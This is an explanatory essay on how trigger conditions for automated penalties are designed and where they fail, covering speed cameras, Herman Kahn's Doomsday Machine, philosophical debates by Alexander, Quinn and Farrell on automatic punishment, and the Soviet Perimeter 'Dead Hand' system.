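# Trigger conditions for automated sanctions: unforeseen cases, wrong targets and rogue actors

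## What an automated sanction is and what its trigger must decide

An automated sanction is a penalty that a device or a fixed procedure imposes once certain conditions hold, with little or no human decision at that moment. A speed camera that sends out fines is one example. Welfare agencies and online platforms also impose automated sanctions, and nuclear strategists have considered the most extreme kind, retaliation that nobody has to order. In every case, somebody must write in advance the test that sets off the penalty, called the trigger condition. Whether the penalty falls on real offenders, and only on them, depends largely on how well this condition is written.

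The best-known automated sanction is imaginary. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described the Doomsday Machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) and again in *The Arms Race and Its Hazards* (1960), an article for the journal *Daedalus*. Kahn supposed that the United States could build, for, say, $10 billion, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach, and be connected to a computer that received signals from sensors all over the country. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set the device off. Kahn meant this partly as satire on the strategic ideas of the day, but in a note to the article he guessed that a well-funded project could produce something close to it by 1970 for $10 billion to $100 billion. Such a device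 would most likely work by releasing enormous amounts of radioactivity or by upsetting the climate.

### Why anyone would automate a penalty

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. If the act happens anyway, carrying out the threat repairs nothing and may also hurt the threatener. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) reproduces a passage from Kahn's book which argues that, after a nuclear attack, a president whose anger abates for long enough will realise that the damage cannot be undone, and that revenge may make less sense than making the best of a bad situation. An enemy can foresee this and may attack, expecting the president to hold back.

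A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes the threatener would carry it out. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that in principle it need not matter how much the threatener would suffer, provided the other side believes the threat. Pedestrians, for example, stop trucks by walking out in front of them. But it is hard to make the other side believe such a threat. The Soviet leaders would expect the Americans to reconsider at the last moment and find a way to grant what Schelling's children called "one more chance".

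The remedy is commitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a response one might not choose when the time comes. An army commits itself by burning the bridge behind it, so that an advancing enemy can no longer count on its retreat. Kahn called such strategies the "rationality of irrationality", meaning that it can be sensible to commit irrevocably to an act that would be senseless to carry out. He illustrated this with the game of Chicken, an example he took from Bertrand Russell, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who can convince the other that he is unable to swerve will win, unless the other driver is using the same strategy.

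A machine that retaliates automatically is another way to commit to a threat by giving up the choice not to carry it out. Schelling thought that arranging to have no choice would not even be crazy, provided the Soviets understood with certainty what would follow if they broke the rules and had control over themselves. The second condition matters because no threat deters an accident, and a threat against a government does little to deter a subordinate who has stopped obeying it.

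The same reasoning holds for much smaller penalties. Schelling gives the example of tanks facing a riot. Their crews have machine guns, but the crowd may not believe a threat as drastic as firing on it. A mildly electrified bumper is a more credible threat because it does little harm and nobody has to decide to use it.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether automation makes a threat more believable to British respondents. In its scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. Some respondents read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, others that a computer would. In the most favourable test, with a sample of 800 members of the public, the computer version raised the perceived probability of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points more than the Putin version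 did. Two later studies dropped the sentence about who had the final say, and the results across all three were inconsistent. Among 117 members of Parliament, automation brought no significant gain in credibility. That sample is small and could have missed a modest effect. But of the people surveyed, politicians are the most like those such a threat would have to sway, so a government that gave up control of its weapons to gain credibility might gain less than the theory implies.

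### Why Kahn rejected the machine

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accident, and controllable. He rated the Doomsday Machine above any existing or proposed weapon system on the first five.

The device is obviously frightening. It is inexorable because the signals that trigger it travel faster than the shock waves that might destroy it, and because it has no operator whose feelings an enemy could work on. It is persuasive because anyone can understand what it does, and it would probably cost little compared with the weapons budgets of 1960. He expected a lower risk of accidental or unauthorised use than with hundreds of dispersed missiles and bombers, because a single simple device has few buttons and few places where trouble can start. He set coding errors aside as "an important technical consideration", and thought the remaining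 risk would still be too high to accept. He wrote that even a 1 in 100 chance of accidental war each year would be unsatisfactory, because nobody could let that continue indefinitely. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war within thirty years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent.

The machine fails on control because its chief merit is that it is inexorable, which requires that nobody can stop it. Suppose the designers add a switch that lets the president halt it after a mistaken detection. The president can then also use the switch after a real attack, and an enemy who knows about it can again hope for one more chance. Designers can trade some inexorability for some control, but they cannot have both in full.

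Kahn chose control, arguing that however well a deterrent works, one must still ask what happens if it fails, and that this one would "kill too many people, and kill them too automatically". Giving the button to leaders instead of a computer would meet the complaint about automatic killing, but Kahn thought the machine would remain unacceptable, because neither the United States nor NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the entire world. He believed that Western publics would reluctantly live with a remote risk of one or two hundred million deaths, but would not buy a system whose malfunction could kill one or two billion, even if it made deterrence more reliable.

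In two years of briefings, Kahn found that senior officers and civilians almost universally rejected the machine. The exceptions were certain scientists and engineers, who in his view focused only on making deterrence as effective as possible. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn also reported that most people preferred a force that was open to a clever attack but safe from accidents over an invulnerable one with a one percent risk of accidental war. Briefing audiences are hardly a representative sample, but their preference makes sense if they doubted that any trigger would be right every time.

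### Five questions for a trigger

A court that means to punish someone has several things to establish first. A trigger condition must establish the same things, through a rule that its author wrote before the event, or else go ahead without them:

1. Did the event happen?
2. Is it of the forbidden kind?
3. Who did it?
4. On whose authority did they act?
5. Is there an excuse?

New York's traffic cameras show how ordinary law handles the things a trigger must decide. A camera measures a car's speed and a computer can compare it with the limit, which settles the event and its kind. The camera does not identify the driver. It records the number plate as a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the designer cares about. The city's speed-camera law, the New York State Senate's *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply* (2025), deals with this by making the owner pay. It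 covers authority in a clause, reproduced by the legal reference site LegalFix, that makes the owner liable if the driver had the owner's permission, "express or implied". The state's red-light camera law, the New York State Senate's *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply with traffic-control indications*, gives an example of an excuse. An owner who had reported the car stolen has a valid defence, which a tribunal or court hears. A photograph doesn't show permission or theft, so people decide those questions afterwards, which they can do because a fine is easy to cancel.

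Kahn's five-bomb rule answers only the first two questions, and crudely. Sensors can count explosions, and the rule treats any five over the United States as an attack, presumably so that one accident would not end the world. But five explosions are only a proxy for an attack. Kahn reports in the same article that the Atomic Energy Commission was planning to dig an artificial harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosives. Five charges used to dig that harbour would satisfy the condition, but four warheads on four cities or an attack with germs would not. A longer list of forbidden acts, like the criminal code for the Soviet Union that Kahn imagined for a variant of the machine, has other problems.

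The rule does not check who launched an attack, whether their government authorized it, or whether there was an excuse, such as an accident. In a case Kahn described, an American Polaris submarine accidentally fires missiles at the United States, and its commander gets a warning through before they land. Kahn feared that war might still follow, because each side might be afraid to wait while the other worked out what had happened. The commander's message would at least give human leaders a reason to hold back, but the computer has no input for messages and would go on counting explosions. It also could not distinguish a strike ordered by Moscow from one by a rogue officer, the kind of attack that sets off a doomsday machine in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964).

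A designer can also decide by decree who is responsible. On October 22, 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Americas as a Soviet attack on itself, requiring "a full retaliatory response". Moscow would be held responsible no matter who fired the missile or on what orders. New York's law treats car owners in much the same way. Such a rule has some merit, since it gives the party held responsible a strong reason to keep control of the missiles or the car, but it doesn't make that party guilty. Schelling thought that merely affirming the policy must have made a single explosion somewhat more likely to start a full-scale nuclear war, and he noted that the Soviet leadership might not have fully premeditated such a launch.

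### Three kinds of error

A trigger that gets one of these questions wrong produces one of three errors. A false alarm occurs when the trigger condition is met but there has been no offence. A missed offence occurs when there has been an offence but the condition is not met. A wrong target occurs when there has been an offence but the penalty falls on someone who should not bear it. Writers on early-warning systems usually call the first two errors false positives and false negatives.

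All three errors occur with speed cameras. Cunningham (2026) reported in *C&AG* that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. The fines came to hundreds of thousands of euros, and the drivers' penalty points also had to be removed. Some of these drivers may still have been speeding, since a faulty camera is no evidence either way.

A fault in some English motorway speed cameras produced first false alarms and then missed offences. The cameras enforce a speed limit that changes with the traffic, and a technical anomaly affected how they interacted with the signs that display it. The fault came to light in 2025, after someone challenged an alleged offence on the M5. It affected 154 cameras along 440 miles of road, and more than a year later ministers could not say when they would have it fixed, while speeding drivers escaped prosecution (Ames, 2026,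 *Speed camera go-slow continues*). In November 2026 the Home Office revoked its approval of the camera type (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*). The official inquiry found ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control (Ames, 2026, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*).

An automated sanction can hit the wrong target even when nothing malfunctions. A woman lends her car to a friend, the friend speeds, the camera measures the speed correctly and the fine goes to her. Whether she is the wrong target depends on who ought to pay, which is a moral and legal question that can't be settled by measurement. New York's legislature has decided that she should pay because she gave the friend permission to drive. Hardly anyone would say she should pay if a thief had been driving.

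Kahn's machine would kill the wrong people even if it worked as designed. If the Soviet leadership ordered an attack and the sensors counted correctly, the machine would kill Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Kahn saw this as an advantage, because most deterrents destroy populations and not the people who make the decisions. But the machine would also kill the rest of the world's three billion inhabitants, nearly all of whom would have had no say in the attack.

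## The ideal trigger: what a just machine would have to know

In *The Doomsday Machine* (1980), Lawrence Alexander, a legal philosopher at the University of San Diego, gave the name of Kahn's machine to an imaginary device that kills only the guilty. Its satellite detects every criminal act and the state of mind of the person committing it. When it finds a guilty person, it fires a disintegration ray, whether the crime is murder or deliberate overparking, and nobody can prevent the punishment once the satellite has detected the crime.

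The satellite fires only if all of these conditions hold:

- The act is a crime, in a society that has made only clear violations of other people's moral rights criminal.
- The person knew that it was a crime.
- The person had no recognised excuse or justification.
- The person was not acting in the heat of passion or under duress.
- The person was not too young, too feeble or too mentally unbalanced to be capable of a crime.

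Everyone in this society also knows about the satellite, and lawmakers can change crimes and penalties only for future acts.

Speed cameras and Kahn's computer test at most the first condition. Even Alexander's list is incomplete for states and firms. The satellite destroys individuals for their own acts, so it does not have to check on whose authority they acted. A machine that punished a principal (the state, firm or person on whose behalf others act) would also have to check whether the principal ordered the act or should have prevented it.

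### How Alexander defends the satellite

Alexander first supposes that Victorian judges hanged pickpockets and so deterred some thefts. Most people he polled thought this excessive, and he expected readers to say the same of the satellite at first. He then describes some ways of protecting a house. In one case, a burglar phones a householder to say that he will break in that night, and that he has a very bad heart, so a long search for hidden valuables might kill him. The householder hides the valuables on the top shelf of a closet, goes out, and comes home to find the burglar dead. In another case, a would-be intruder who cannot swim writes to the owner of a castle and tells him to drain the moat. A thief might also promise to climb an unscalable cliff if the owner puts his jewels on top of it.

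Alexander expects few readers to think that owners must make theft safe for thieves. In each case, someone who intends to violate another person's rights knows about a deadly danger and goes ahead anyway. The same is true with the satellite, so Alexander argues that if the householder did nothing excessive, a society that launched the satellite would not be doing anything excessive either.

Alexander next looked for a morally relevant difference between the satellite and the judges, assuming that the judges hanged people only under the satellite's conditions. He and most people he polled thought the chance of escape made no difference, since a machine that caught one offender in three would be no less excessive than one that caught them all. He found that delay made no difference either. His respondents did not mind when he replaced the crocodiles in his moat example with snakes whose venom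 takes a year to kill. Nor did he think the death had to prevent a loss. In his view, a thief who ignores the warning on a booby-trapped diamond has no valid complaint, even though the explosion that kills the thief also destroys the diamond.

Alexander was less sure about human decisions. Suppose an owner comes home to find crocodiles attacking a trespasser who had been warned, and could call them off with a whistle. Alexander left open whether the owner must do so. If the owner must, people who want harsh penalties have a great incentive to build machines that nobody can call off.

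Alexander drew two principles from these cases for penalties that aim at prevention. The wrongful-act principle requires that the person threatened has no right to do the act that triggers the harm. The notice principle requires an adequate warning before anyone carries out the threat. He did not include proportionality, the rule that a penalty must not exceed what the offender deserves, because he thought it belonged to retribution, which he treated as a separate practice with its own rules.

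Alexander accepts the implications of his view. In one example, five hundred sunbathers are trespassing on a courthouse lawn. The sheriff could carry them off, but that would exhaust him, and hiring deputies would drain the town's budget. Alexander holds that the sheriff may instead put a machine gun on the roof, tell the sunbathers that it will start firing on the lawn in five minutes, and leave. If so, the sheriff could conceivably also fire the gun himself, and the town council could make death the penalty for trespass.

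Alexander argues that justice allows competent adults to gamble away what they would otherwise deserve. In his view, committing a crime under the satellite is a terrible gamble but a fair one, because the criminal knows the stakes and has no right to commit the crime.

This defence can tolerate missed offences, since a thief who gets away has no grievance, but it can't so easily tolerate false alarms. Alexander replied that courts are as likely to convict the wrong person of petty larceny as of murder, so the risk of error gives no reason to scale penalties to the gravity of crimes. He did concede that the risk is relevant to how harsh the harshest penalty should be. Suppose a machine checks a million lawfully parked drivers a year and wrongly condemns one in 10,000. The city could refund those 100 people if the penalty were a fine, but the ray would kill them. Without a perfect trigger,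 a designer has a strong reason to keep the penalty small, even if the guilty may have knowingly risked a larger one.

### Whether a warning is enough

The philosopher Alan Goldman argued that a warning cannot justify a penalty that would otherwise be unjust. In a 1979 passage that Alexander quotes, Goldman writes that a society does not justify cutting off thieves' hands by warning that it will do so. The harm needs its own justification, and usually a warning as well. Another of Goldman's examples is a person who threatens to assault anyone he thinks has said something false.

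Alexander answered that the assault example is irrelevant, because people have a right to say such things and the threat therefore breaks the wrongful-act principle. He dismissed the rest as assertion. He is right about the assault example, but the thieves satisfy both of his principles, and he can answer Goldman's judgement about them only with his own cases. Much therefore depends on whether hiding the silver from a man with a weak heart resembles cutting off a hand.

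In *Does Consent Override Proportionality?* (1986), the Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Nino argued that consent does not override proportionality. He attributed a harm to the last voluntary act before it. On this test, the burglar with the bad heart causes his own death, whereas in ordinary punishment judges and prison wardens act after the offender and so cause the harm. That distinction does not affect the satellite, since no official acts after the crime, but Nino's second argument does. A state, unlike a private householder, must justify any device it sets up by its net benefit to society, counting all the harm that would not have happened without it. Nino was willing to accept a fairly harsh penalty for a fairly petty offence if it prevented more harm than it caused and the offender had knowingly taken the risk, but he excluded the death penalty.

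Another reply distinguishes the moat from the cliff. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, discusses a later example of Alexander's in which an owner protects his rose bushes with sharks. Moving the roses to an island that sharks already surround uses an existing danger, while digging a moat and stocking it with sharks creates a new one. Cogley adds that the owner may perhaps build the moat, but may not push a thief into it to save the roses, because killing him would be far out of proportion to the theft.

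Whoever programs a machine to kill trespassers chooses death as the penalty for trespass before knowing who the trespassers will be or why they came. It is therefore hard to believe that a machine may do what a person may not. That would follow if only the push were wrong, and the incentive Alexander noticed would then be real.

### Quinn's narrower argument

Warren Quinn (1985), in *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish*, also used an automatic device to defend punishment, but limited what the device may do. In the paper's opening, reprinted in 1994, Quinn asks where a community gets its right to punish adults. Parents may punish their children because they have to raise them. But adult criminals are not the community's dependents, and locking them up or taking their property would go against their rights if it were not done as punishment.

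Quinn's answer, as Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, reconstructs it, has four steps:

1. People have a right to defend themselves.
2. That right gives them a right to threaten punishment in order to deter wrongful aggression.
3. If they may make such a threat, they may program a device to carry it out.
4. If a device may carry out the threat automatically, people may carry it out by hand.

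Quinn concludes that the punishment does not violate the criminal's rights, since the threat did not. The argument is narrower than Alexander's because it starts from self-defence, which does not permit every threat against every wrong. Nobody may shoot a stranger to stop him overparking, so on Quinn's view nobody may threaten to. The legal theorist Claire Finkelstein thinks even this allows too much, since people may do more to prevent a crime than to punish it. For example, a person may kill to prevent a rape, but death is too severe a punishment for rape.

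Finkelstein objects mainly to the last two steps. Someone who installs a device chooses the threat and the penalty together, and can justify that choice by the crimes it will prevent. Someone who only makes a threat has to choose again after it has failed, when it is too late to prevent the crime. An argument that moves from automatic punishment to punishment by people therefore assumes away the hardest problem, how to justify harming a person at that point. Cogley makes a related objection. Someone who installs a retaliating device foresees that it will harm offenders but does not intend the harm, as Quinn admitted, whereas a court that sends someone to prison does intend it.

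Quinn also denied that a community may punish an aggressor solely to deter other people, because that would use him as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, replied that a victim may justify such punishment by the right of self-protection on which Quinn relies, and that state officials may invoke the same right to protect other people. If Otsuka is right, a designer may set a penalty for its effect on everyone who hears about it, even when the offender is no longer dangerous. Self-protection would then limit automated penalties less than Quinn supposed.

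### Farrell's device and why it does not justify ordinary threats

Daniel Farrell's *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990) gives the clearest definition of the machine these arguments share. People can program an automated retaliation device to retaliate against aggression, and nobody can deactivate it for a set period once it is in place. Unlike the doomsday devices of fiction, it can impose any penalty its owner chooses. Farrell called Alexander's plan to program death for every offence "very odd". He thought the device may do no more than a victim could do in direct self-defence against the same offence.

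Under Farrell's principle P3, a person may install such a device if the only alternative is to remain at greater risk of suffering unjust harm, provided the programmed penalty stays within certain limits.

The case for P3 is that the device lowers the absolute probability that innocent people will be harmed, while raising the conditional probability that a person will be harmed if he attacks someone. Anyone can avoid the second risk by not attacking, and nobody has a right to attack. A device that deterred every attack would therefore protect the innocent without hurting anyone.

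Installing the device is one act and needs one justification, whereas an ordinary threat involves two acts, making it and enforcing it, and a good reason for the first may not be a good reason for the second. Farrell rejected what he called the "direct view", which he attributed to Alexander and Quinn, that whatever justifies the device also justifies making the same threat in words and then carrying it out.

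To show this, Farrell imagined two people alone on a desert island. One expects the other to try to kill him and threatens to kill the other man if he does. The other man attacks anyway and fails. He then has a complete change of heart, and the victim has conclusive evidence that he will never attack anyone again. Farrell holds that killing him now would be unjustified, unless one argues that he deserves it, because it would no longer protect anybody. Otsuka's reason for punishing does not apply either, since there is nobody else on the island to deter. Yet P3 would have allowed the victim to install a device that kills the attacker in this situation.

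Farrell concluded that threats may sometimes be enforced. If people could justifiably make threats but never enforce them, nobody would believe their threats once one had been ignored. Suppose that the victim on the island still has reason to fear a second attack. Ordinary self-defence would entitle him to imprison the attacker for six months, but he has threatened two years, which is about what it would take to prevent another attempt. The attacker might object that the victim put his own credibility at stake by making the threat. Farrell answers that enforcement is a necessary part of a strategy that moves risk from innocent people to those who would wrong them, so the victim may impose the two years, provided that his reason for doing so still holds when he acts.

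So even a perfect detector of guilt can miss something relevant. Alexander's satellite tests the offender's mind only at the moment of the crime, so in his version with a year's delay, it would destroy a person who had reformed in the meantime. A designer could add a test for future danger, but an offender who could pass it might then expect to escape, which would weaken the threat.

### Whom a real machine would hit

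Alexander, Quinn and Farrell all assume a machine that hits only wrongdoers. Alexander's protective devices include vicious dogs, crocodiles and spring guns (guns that an intruder sets off), and he explicitly stipulates that they are all "somehow programmed" to be no threat to anyone who is ignorant, mistaken or excused. He also describes several cases in which that stipulation would not be enough, because it is unclear whether the person should count as a wrongdoer.

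One such case is the sincere objector. Conscientious objectors, revolutionaries with moral motives and ordinary soldiers on the wrong side of a war may violate other people's rights while believing they are doing their duty. If they know that the act is illegal and what the penalty is, Alexander's two principles permit the harm. He was not convinced that this settles the matter. He suggested that a moral error may be a kind of bad luck whose burden everyone should share, for instance by confining such offenders in a quarantine so pleasant that the rest of society gives up as much as they do. Better detection would not help, because even if the satellite could read an objector's mind perfectly, its designer would still have to decide whether sincerity is an excuse.

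A speed bump jolts a reckless driver and a driver rushing a very ill passenger to hospital in the same way, although the second may be morally required to speed. The bump responds to speed, which is only a proxy for recklessness. Alexander notes that it cannot make exceptions, but that the authorities might compensate excused drivers for the damage. Compensation works for a broken axle but would not work for the satellite, which leaves nobody to compensate.

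Laws can have the same fault as speed bumps. Lawmakers sometimes forbid more than they need to because a narrower rule would be too vague to give fair warning, too costly to administer or too open to abuse by officials. Alexander reports that some poaching laws are deliberately stricter than desirable because lawmakers expect some disobedience. A human warden can overlook a harmless breach of such a law, but an automatic device would enforce even the part that nobody wanted enforced. This problem never arises in the satellite's world because Alexander stipulates that every crime there is a clear violation of someone's rights. His ideal trigger therefore needs an ideal criminal code as well as an ideal sensor.

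Strict liability, which means punishing people without proof of fault, goes further than an overbroad law, because people who break an overbroad law at least know that they are risking a penalty. Alexander points out that people punished under strict liability, or for negligence, may have no notice that their actions will trigger a penalty. An owner whose friend speeds in her car is in a similar position, although New York can tell her beforehand that she will have to pay for other people's driving.

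Alexander does not resolve whether the notice principle requires an offender to know the exact penalty, or whether the gamble is still fair if the offender underestimates the odds of getting caught or does not believe the warning. Alexander says only that fair gambles exist and that a state can in principle give the notice they require. A secret machine would fail the notice requirement, however accurate its trigger.

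All these people at least did the act that the trigger condition describes. A real machine would also harm people who had not done it. Farrell (1995), in *Deterrence and the Just Distribution of Harm*, concedes in a note that no such device would in practice harm only those who have wilfully wronged others, and that everyone would know this. Its builders would have to justify both the wrongful harms and the risk and fear that they impose on everyone by switching it on. Farrell leaves that justification for another occasion, since he uses the device only in a thought experiment about ordinary threats, where he can assume perfect aim.

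His own reasoning about probabilities shows how rarely the device must err to make innocent people safer. Let *p* be an innocent person's yearly chance of suffering wrongful harm without the device, *q* the lower chance with it, and *f* the chance that the device itself will harm that person by mistake. If the harms are equally bad and rarely coincide, the total risk changes from *p* to about *q* + *f*, so the innocent are safer only if *f* is smaller than *p* − *q*. For example, if the device cuts the risk of attack from 5 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it must wrongly harm fewer than 3 in 10,000 innocent people a year. Where crime is already rare, *p* is small, and *f* must be even smaller.

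Passing this test would not make the device just, because the people it harms may not be the people it saves. The philosopher David Boonin raised a similar problem about threatening to punish offenders' children. Suppose the threat deterred so many crimes that five innocent people escaped harm for every child punished. Cogley replies that a victim may justly shift harm onto an attacker because the attacker's own wrongdoing made it inevitable that somebody would suffer. The children did no such wrong, so the number of people saved cannot justify punishing them. The same reasoning applies to the victims of a false alarm and to populations under the threat of nuclear retaliation. Farrell explicitly limits his principles to threats against wrongdoers.

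A defender of the machine can answer that a false alarm is an accident, while punishing a child is deliberate. Alexander notes that the philosopher Robert Nozick seemed to make a similar distinction between violating the rights of known individuals and imposing a risk on people nobody can identify in advance. Society routinely imposes such risks through traffic, pollution and criminal trials that sometimes convict the innocent. Alexander says that which of these risks are fair is one of the most difficult questions in social philosophy, and does not try to answer it.

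The comparison with trials shows that a penal system can be acceptable even though it makes mistakes. But a court hears the accused before sentencing and can release a prisoner when new evidence turns up, and the satellite does neither. The fair-gamble argument doesn't apply to the satellite's innocent victims either, because they never chose to take the risk. A thief can avoid the ray by not stealing, but an innocent person has no comparable way to avoid being hit by mistake.

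## Perimeter: the trigger of the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union built something close to Kahn's machine, although specialists still disagree about how close. Kahn's machine would kill everyone on earth, but Soviet planners wanted only to ensure that their missiles would hit the United States even if an attack on Moscow had already killed everyone with the authority to launch them. Strategists call such an attack decapitation. The journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders came to fear it in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe.

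The planners also doubted that a launch order would reach the missiles that survived. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, records a calculation by A. S. Kalashnikov, a senior Soviet missile tester, that the country could launch only 2 percent of its missiles after an all-out nuclear strike. Two research institutes had estimated 6 and 10 percent. Kalashnikov blamed poor communications, such as the reliance on a single military cable between Moscow and the Far East.

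The engineers designed Perimeter to solve this problem. It consisted of well-protected rockets with radio transmitters that could broadcast the launch order in flight. "Dead Hand" is a nickname for the arrangement that would launch these rockets when no leader was left to order it. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, which has made it harder to tell what the Soviets built.

### From a crisis to a launch

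The fullest recent account comes from a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. It draws on a book by Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter. In peacetime, Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order. For the missiles to fly without a final order from the leadership, four things had to happen:

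1. The leadership issued a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order and gave a reserve command post conditional authority to send one.
2. Sensors registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The reserve post established that it had lost contact with both the leadership and the central command post of the General Staff.
4. The reserve post sent up the command missiles, which passed the launch order directly to the surviving silos.

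The first condition requires only that certain people have sent a certain command. It is a proxy for the leaders' consent to retaliation and for a real danger of attack. The command is fairly good evidence of consent, since Podvig thinks that the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff all had to take part in the call that preceded it. It is weaker evidence of danger, because it launched nothing by itself and so the threshold for giving it was not especially high.

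Soviet officials could also believe for years that they were in a crisis. In an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the former Soviet official Vitalii Kataev recalled that the Central Committee's defence department considered the early 1980s a "pre-wartime period" and kept somebody on duty every night. *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (Barrett, RAND, 2016) adds that Soviet leaders temporarily mistook a NATO exercise in 1983 for cover for a nuclear strike. They could therefore have armed Perimeter when the United States had no intention of attacking.

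The second condition relies on up to four physical signs of a nuclear explosion. Light sensors detect the flash, radiation detectors pick up the radiation, seismic sensors measure the shock in the ground, and pressure gauges measure the blast wave in the air. An earthquake also shakes the ground, and a large meteorite can produce both a flash and a blast wave, so the signs are much better evidence together than separately.

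The sources list the sensors differently. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems, named light, radioactivity and air pressure. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, named ground shock, light and radiation. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) lists ground shock, radiation and air pressure. Radiation appears on all three lists, but none of these accounts explains how the system combined the readings or how many explosions it required. Even perfect sensors would establish only that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil, which the system's designers used as a proxy for an American attack.

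The third condition tests whether the communication links still work, and uses their failure as a proxy for the leaders' deaths. Such a failure is a poor proxy on its own, because links also fail through overload, sabotage or faulty equipment. But the condition keeps the reserve post out of the decision while the leaders can still make it themselves.

Since all the conditions must hold at once, each one makes a false alarm less likely but adds a way to miss a real attack. If a surprise attack killed the leaders before they could issue the preliminary command, the reserve post would have no authority to respond. An attack that killed them with conventional bombs would not set off the explosion sensors.

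The fourth step is the best documented, because the Soviets tested it within view of American intelligence. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), by a former American launch-control officer, reconstructs the test of November 13, 1984 from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a radio station in the Moscow military district a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so that the station could act on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an intercontinental missile there, which left its silo and flew towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American trackers saw two launches 40 minutes apart and at first thought the test was unremarkable.

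According to Blair, the station would use a buried antenna in a war to reach command missiles up to 600 miles away. These would launch themselves and broadcast the order over all the missile fields, and the combat missiles would fire without any action by their local crews. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book that Podvig edited, estimates that each command missile could transmit for 20 to 50 minutes.

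### Whether it was automatic

The accounts agree that people had to switch the system on, and that the last step could run without the missile crews. They disagree about whether anyone still had to decide to launch once the sensors had registered explosions and the links had gone dead.

Korobushin told John Hines in December 1992 that the system would launch all the remaining missiles even if an attack had destroyed every command centre and killed every leader, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that it was switched off and that the military would activate it only in a crisis. Blair came close to the same view, saying that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" but that everything else was automatic. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought this unlikely but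 by no means impossible.

Surikov contradicted Korobushin nine months later. He told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger, and that the head of his institute and the Communist Party secretary for military industry had both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, evidently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. According to Surikov, nobody ever built the trigger. If that is right, Korobushin had helped to stop the device that he later described as working.

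Hines and colleagues prepared both interview records from notes, so either may contain mistakes. But Surikov had little reason to invent the rejection of his own design, and General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser to the General Staff, supports his account. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes Danilevich as saying that the Soviets had explored automatic systems, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. But it also reports that several other interviewees said the automatic trigger was in place for use in crises.

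A document from 1985 is better evidence than any of these recollections. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) translates a passage from it by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department for military industry. Belyakov complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the top leadership would activate in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". The test that Blair describes took place in November 1984. If it had demonstrated a fully automated system, Belyakov would hardly have been asking for one the next year.

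The Soviets also considered a different automatic design, which used a timer. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the supreme commander could have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command missiles would have launched if no order to stop arrived within a set period. A leader could have responded to a warning at once and cancelled the response if the warning proved false. The planners rejected this design because they could not be sure of stopping the countdown. If communications failed, a living leader might have been unable to send the order to stop, so the failure by itself could have started a war.

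Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but that it never won enough support among the leadership and the command system never used it. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. ABC News, drawing on Nicholas Thompson's interviews with Yarynich and others, also reported that the machine "wasn't totally automatic".

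The evidence therefore suggests that a person had to act before the command missiles could launch. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom that person had. An officer who could weigh the evidence and refuse to launch would be a real safeguard, but a team that only carried out mechanical procedures after the indicators lit up would add much less, and the system would still be an automated sanction in practice.

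The United States had a similar arrangement that relied on people. According to Blair, American commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These conditions were much the same as Perimeter's, and the commanders could misjudge them for the same reasons.

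Much less is public about the system today. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert. Podvig wrote in February 2025 that the current procedure may differ in some respects from the Soviet one but probably still works in basically the same way. Since 2020, Russia's official doctrine has mentioned reliable data on a ballistic missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Russia added data on a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. These clauses suggest that Russia might respond before anything explodes, which the Dead Hand conditions do not allow. Podvig cautions that they may be meant to make an attacker less certain, and that they do not show which option Russia would prefer.

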